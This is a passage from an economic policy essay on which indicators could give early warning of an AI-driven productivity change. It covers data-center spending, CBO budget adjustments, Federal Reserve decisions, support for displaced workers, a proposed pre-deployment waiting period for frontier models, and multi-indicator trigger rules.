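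In July, Soto and colleagues found that investment was still growing rapidly. Carollo and colleagues also report sharply higher investment in data centers, along with higher prices for memory chips. Because of those higher prices, some of the extra spending buys no extra computing power. But the cost of computing power on leading AI chips has fallen steeply. Spending could therefore overstate or understate growth in computing power, and a count of chips weighted by their computing power would be more informative.

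Even a perfect count would mainly measure the expectations of a few large companies. These companies know more about AI than most people and are risking their own money, so their spending deserves more weight than what executives say on earnings calls. But they could be wrong about demand. Enthusiasm for new equipment misled Frank Morris in the 1980s, though it helped Alan Greenspan in the 1990s. A slowdown would be just as hard to interpret. Soto and colleagues note that it could mean companies have built enough, expect lower returns, or can't get financing.

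Electricity consumption is closer to actual use, since an idle data center draws much less power than a busy one, but national totals are too broad to show much. If data centers used 5 percent of a country's electricity and their consumption grew 20 percent in a year, total consumption would rise by 1 percent, which a hot summer could also cause. The mild reading for electricity in Stanford's tracker is therefore weak evidence. Separate figures for data centers would be a much better signal, although they would measure how heavily the computers were used and not the value of what they produced.

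### How the indicators compare

No indicator in the table has been tested in an AI transformation, so the leads are judgments about what should happen. The last row gives labor productivity for comparison.

| Indicator | Possible lead over productivity | Delay before publication | Risk of false alarm | Can it identify AI as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records of young workers | Months to a few years | About a month | High: hiring can slow for many reasons | Partly, by comparing occupations and ages |
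| Share of firms using AI | Months to years | A few weeks | High: use may be trivial, and questions change | Identifies use, but not its effects |
| Executives' reports and earnings calls | Perhaps a year or more | Weeks to months | High: executives tend to be optimistic | Only in the executives' opinion |
| Long-term real interest rates | Years, if investors foresee the change | None | High: debt and monetary policy also move them | No |
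| Data-center construction and chip purchases | One to several years | One to three months | High: expected demand may not appear | Identifies spending on AI, but not its benefits |
| Electricity use | Months | One to two months | Moderate: weather and other industries matter | Only with separate figures for data centers |
| Labor productivity | None | Five weeks, then years to confirm a small change | Moderate, if one waits for several quarters | No |

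## How much notice policy needs

Some policies need a few weeks' notice and others need years, so an indicator can be too late for one decision and early enough for another. It also matters how easily a government can undo a mistake. A central bank that cuts interest rates too soon can raise them at its next meeting, but a new tax may last for decades.

| Decision | Time to take and reverse it | Could a quarterly productivity figure arrive in time? | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed change |
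|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Weeks, though the effects take a year or more | Yes, but without proof of a new trend | Higher inflation | Needless unemployment |
| Budget forecasts | Months, but spending based on them can last | Yes, but small changes take too long to confirm | Possibly trillions of dollars in borrowing | Spending cuts or tax rises that nobody needed |
| Unemployment support and retraining | Weeks if a program exists, a year or more if not | Often not, but jobs data are quicker | Low, if only people who lose their jobs qualify | Lost savings and long spells without work |
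| Tax reform | Years in both directions | Only if the change is gradual | Less investment | Falling revenue when more people need help |
| Limits on AI development | Days or weeks, if the law already allows them | No | Some months' delay to useful models | Possibly permanent |

### The budget forecast

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects how much the federal government will collect, spend and borrow. In February 2026 it added an AI adjustment to its baseline for the first time. The adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in nonfarm businesses over the coming decade, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*. By 2036 this makes output 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, according to Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out*.

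Luck, writing for CSIS, uses CBO's estimates to show what an error would cost. A lasting change of 0.1 points in productivity growth changes the deficit by about $300 billion over ten years. If AI contributed nothing, the adjustment would make projected borrowing about $300 billion too low. That is a little over 1 percent of the $24.4 trillion in deficits that CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* projects for 2027–2036.

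Luck worries about a much bigger mistake. He estimates that the government would borrow an extra $1.1 trillion over the decade if hiring returns to normal and half of the recent slowdown in hours reverses, and an extra $2.2 trillion if the whole labor-driven part of the acceleration disappears.

At $300 billion for each tenth of a point, $2.2 trillion equals about 0.73 points of growth a year, or seven times CBO's adjustment for AI. CBO's forecast could be that far off only if CBO expected much of the recent acceleration to last for reasons other than AI. Even if the acceleration was luck, that wouldn't tell us what growth rate CBO assumes, so the $2.2 trillion is better read as the cost if Congress taxes and spends as though the acceleration were permanent.

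Most of this cost would come in the later years. If growth is 0.73 points too low every year, the shortfall in output is ten times as large in the tenth year as in the first. Ignoring interest, about $40 billion of the $2.2 trillion falls in the first year, $240 billion in the first three years combined, and $400 billion in the last year. A government that noticed the error after three years and changed its plans could avoid almost nine-tenths of the cost.

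National productivity figures are even slower to reveal a change. At the lowest of the three noise levels used earlier, detecting a change of 0.73 points takes about 56 quarters, or 14 years. That is longer than the ten-year budget window, so budget forecasters need evidence from industries and firms.

Forecasters could also underestimate AI. Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square that he would assume a bigger boost than 0.1 points, though he doesn't think anybody can know the right number. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra half point of TFP growth would leave federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after thirty years. CBO projects that debt will rise from 101 to 175 percent of GDP, so the extra growth would cancel about half of the increase.

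But 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for example, raises existing retirees' benefits in line with prices, so retirees would fall further behind workers. Congress might well decide to share some of the gains with them, which would shrink the saving.

Helping displaced workers would also use up some of the budget gain from AI. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) cites an estimate by Yale's Budget Lab that AI could reduce the annual deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP by 2035. The reduction falls to 0.8 percent of GDP after allowing for people who leave the labor force and for some spending on displaced workers.

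Luck's figure is easy to confuse with a more optimistic one from Bove (2026). *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* describes a paper by Brookings and Federal Reserve economists in which AI cuts the deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to as little as 2 percent. This $2.2 trillion is a possible gain, and it appears to refer to the deficit in 2036 alone. The economists expect side effects, such as longer retirements, to cancel more than half of it.

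### The Federal Reserve in 2026

Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are counting on productivity gains from AI to lower inflation, according to The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (2026). Lawder and Cowan reported in February that CBO's small AI adjustment weakened the Trump administration's case for lower interest rates, a case Warsh had also adopted.

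In January, CBO (2026) projected that the Federal Reserve's main interest rate would fall to 3.4 percent by the end of 2026. But on 8 December, the day the 4.9 percent productivity figure came out, Mutikani (2026) reported that economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise the rate the next day to between 4.00 and 4.25 percent.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, argued in a February speech, *The AI Moment?* (Daly 2026), that firms invest, experiment and learn long before their gains appear in national productivity. A central bank that waits for those figures could hold back growth that the economy can sustain without inflation. She recommends looking for early signs by studying detailed data and asking businesses what they are changing, as Greenspan did in the 1990s.

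Daly worked at the San Francisco Fed at the time and recalls its economists walking factory floors. They found many firms using computers to save money. She considers it more significant that firms were also asking how to redesign production around the technology.

By that standard, the signs in February were weak. Daly describes financial firms that use AI to review loan documents and check applications but leave the rest of the process as it was. She compares this to putting an electric motor in a steam-powered factory and leaving the factory floor unchanged.

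The case for waiting rests partly on current inflation. Labor costs per unit of output rose 1.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. If productivity growth fell back from 2.4 to 1.5 percent and pay growth didn't change, those costs would rise 2.7 percent. A central bank that had cut rates because of the 2.4 percent figure would then have added to inflation that was already too high.

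A real AI boom might not justify lower interest rates either, because data-center construction and expectations of higher incomes could add to demand years before AI lowers inflation. Dynan and colleagues note that CBO expects each percentage-point increase in TFP growth to raise interest rates by about one percentage point.

Daly mentions that stable food and energy prices helped in the 1990s. Oil prices rose in 2026, so the Federal Reserve has less room to be patient now. It can still collect the evidence she wants while holding off on rate cuts until inflation falls or the evidence gets much stronger. Waiting may keep some people out of work unnecessarily, a serious drawback given slow hiring in late 2026.

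### Support for workers, and the taxes that pay for it

Governments can support unemployed people without knowing whether AI is raising productivity. The Labor Department publishes the number of new claims for unemployment benefits every week, only a few days after the week ends. A sudden rise in layoffs would show up in that number months before the first productivity figure covering the same period, although the claims data would not include people who never got a first job.

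The cause of a layoff also matters less here. Elmendorf told The Center Square that attempts to find out why people lost their jobs are "generally not very successful, and also not very relevant". He favors helping people who lose work for any reason outside their control.

He would start with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for training, job placement and wage support for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Its authorization lapsed in 2022. In fiscal 2021 Congress gave it $633.6 million, or about $5,900 for each of the 107,454 people it served.

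Dynan and colleagues consider a scenario where AI reduces the number of people in work by 2 percent, or more than 3 million Americans. Offering each of them similar help would cost about $19 billion, on top of ordinary unemployment benefits. If the job losses never came, the main cost would be keeping offices and trainers ready, which is cheap compared with trying to build the program during a wave of layoffs.

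The speed of a transformation affects how many workers need support. When demand for an occupation declines slowly, some workers retire and fewer young people enter, so firms lay off fewer people. A transformation within a few years would leave much less time for this adjustment.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes Jason Goldman, a former White House official, who recalls that internet policy came years after the consequences. The act would make AI companies pay for training and a stronger safety net.

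Tax reform takes longer and is harder to reverse. Bove reports that individual income taxes supply about 52 percent of federal revenue and corporate taxes about 6 percent. The United States generally taxes wages more heavily than capital income. If the government collected 30 percent of labor income and 20 percent of capital income, a shift of 5 percent of GDP from labor income to capital income would reduce revenue by 0.5 percent of GDP, or about $160 billion a year.

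Faster growth could more than make up for this. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, all the gains go to owners of capital and 6 percent of workers lose their jobs, yet debt after thirty years is still 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's projection. That result assumes the government doesn't respond to the disruption, and Elmendorf considers such inaction neither likely nor desirable. Congress therefore needn't raise capital taxes at the first drop in the labor share. But it could agree now on how it would raise them, since waiting to write the law until wage income had fallen for several years would leave a long gap before the new taxes took effect.

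### A wait shorter than a quarter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much faster kind of decision in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also called for outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

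A wait that began on 1 October 2026 would have ended by 30 December, more than a month before the first productivity figure covering October was published. Even a figure published instantly would not have helped while the company was still testing the model internally.

The decision has to depend on tests of the model, which also take time. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for their assessment, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Evaluators would need to be in place before the wait began, with access to the company's earlier results for comparison.

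One unnecessary wait caused by a false alarm would delay people's access to later models by up to three months. A company that built two much stronger models a year would spend almost half the year waiting, although its researchers could keep using older models. Axios's "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

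A missed change could be much worse, because each model might help build a more capable successor before anyone understood the first. Anthropic has also suggested an international mechanism to slow or pause development. Scientific American reports that this would need participation from the leading laboratories and a credible way to check that they had slowed. Governments would have to negotiate the mechanism in advance because they couldn't do it in 90 days.

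### Faster and better data

The main federal proposal for better statistics is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), known as the AI DATA Act. It would require:

- a monthly survey of employers on job openings, hiring and departures, grouped by industry, occupation and area
- a survey of how people use their time, including their use of digital tools at work
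- long-running surveys that follow the same people's jobs, pay and training
- quarterly figures on firms' use of AI and related changes in hiring
- an annual government report on AI and the workforce

The occupation figures would be the most useful for early warning, since a national total can hide a sharp drop in hiring for one kind of job. The rest of the bill would help more with explaining a change than with detecting it sooner. An annual report is too slow for early warning, and a quarterly requirement would be less frequent than the AI adoption figures the Census Bureau already publishes every two weeks.

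The bill would also protect existing data. Senator Mark Kelly (2026), its lead sponsor, points out that some of the surveys lack express legal authorization, which leaves them vulnerable to cuts.

Kelly introduced the bill with Senators Banks and Young on 10 June 2026. The latest recorded step is its referral to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A House committee has advanced the AWARE Act, which would also require federal statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*.

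The AI DATA Act authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" for the surveys, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. Luck argues that funding them would be among the best investments available. If better data let Congress correct the $2.2 trillion error he describes after three years instead of seven, that would avoid about $880 billion of borrowing, on the assumptions used earlier. Even a 1 percent chance of achieving this would be worth $8.8 billion.

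Payroll companies could provide some data sooner. They process most people's pay at least once a month, so a statistical agency with direct access to their records could publish hiring by age and occupation within about two weeks of a month's end. The agency would have to protect workers' privacy and correct for the small and new firms that these records tend to miss. Using payroll records might cost less than a large new survey, and it would help most with decisions that need notice within weeks.

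Some states want employers to report AI's effects directly. A New York bill that was awaiting the governor's signature in August would require private employers to do so, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). But a company that replaces two departing clerks with one clerk and a chatbot may not know how to count the missing job, which is the same difficulty Elmendorf raises about layoffs.

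### Support that starts automatically

Faster data are of little use if Congress then takes a year to respond. Congress can avoid that delay by writing an automatic response into law beforehand. American unemployment insurance already has one, which extends benefits when unemployment in a state passes set thresholds.

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a national version in 2019. The government would send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous twelve months. Unemployment crossed that threshold in mid-2024 but no recession followed, so the government would have sent out unnecessary payments under her proposal.

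Combining several indicators can prevent many such errors, but it also makes the alarm slower. Suppose a law uses three indicators: new unemployment claims, young workers' hiring in exposed occupations, and the share of working hours that involve AI agents. In an ordinary quarter, each has a 10 percent chance of crossing its threshold by accident. During a real transformation, each has a 60 percent chance of crossing it in any quarter. If the indicators and quarters are independent, the rules compare as follows:

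| Rule | False alarms | Chance of detection in one quarter | Average wait for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | About one a year | 94% | 1.1 quarters |
| Any two | One in nine years | 65% | 1.5 quarters |
| All three | One in 250 years | 22% | 4.6 quarters |

Requiring two indicators looks like a good compromise, since it removes about 90% of the false alarms and adds less than a month and a half to the average wait. Requiring all three adds nearly a year. It also means waiting for the slowest figure to be published, so adding productivity to the list would delay the alarm further.

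Real indicators aren't independent. A rise in interest rates could slow the hiring of young people and increase unemployment claims in the same quarter. If all three indicators always crossed their thresholds together, requiring two wouldn't reduce false alarms, which would come every two and a half years. The best combinations use indicators that go wrong for different reasons. Productivity and the labor share would be a poor pair because an error in measured output affects both.

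A law could also match the response to the strength of the evidence. If one indicator crossed its threshold, the law might trigger a government inquiry and more frequent data collection, which cost little. If two did, it might extend unemployment benefits and open retraining places. Both measures would end automatically once the indicators had stayed below their thresholds for two quarters. Congress could leave tax changes out of the automatic responses, since they take longer to work and are harder to undo.
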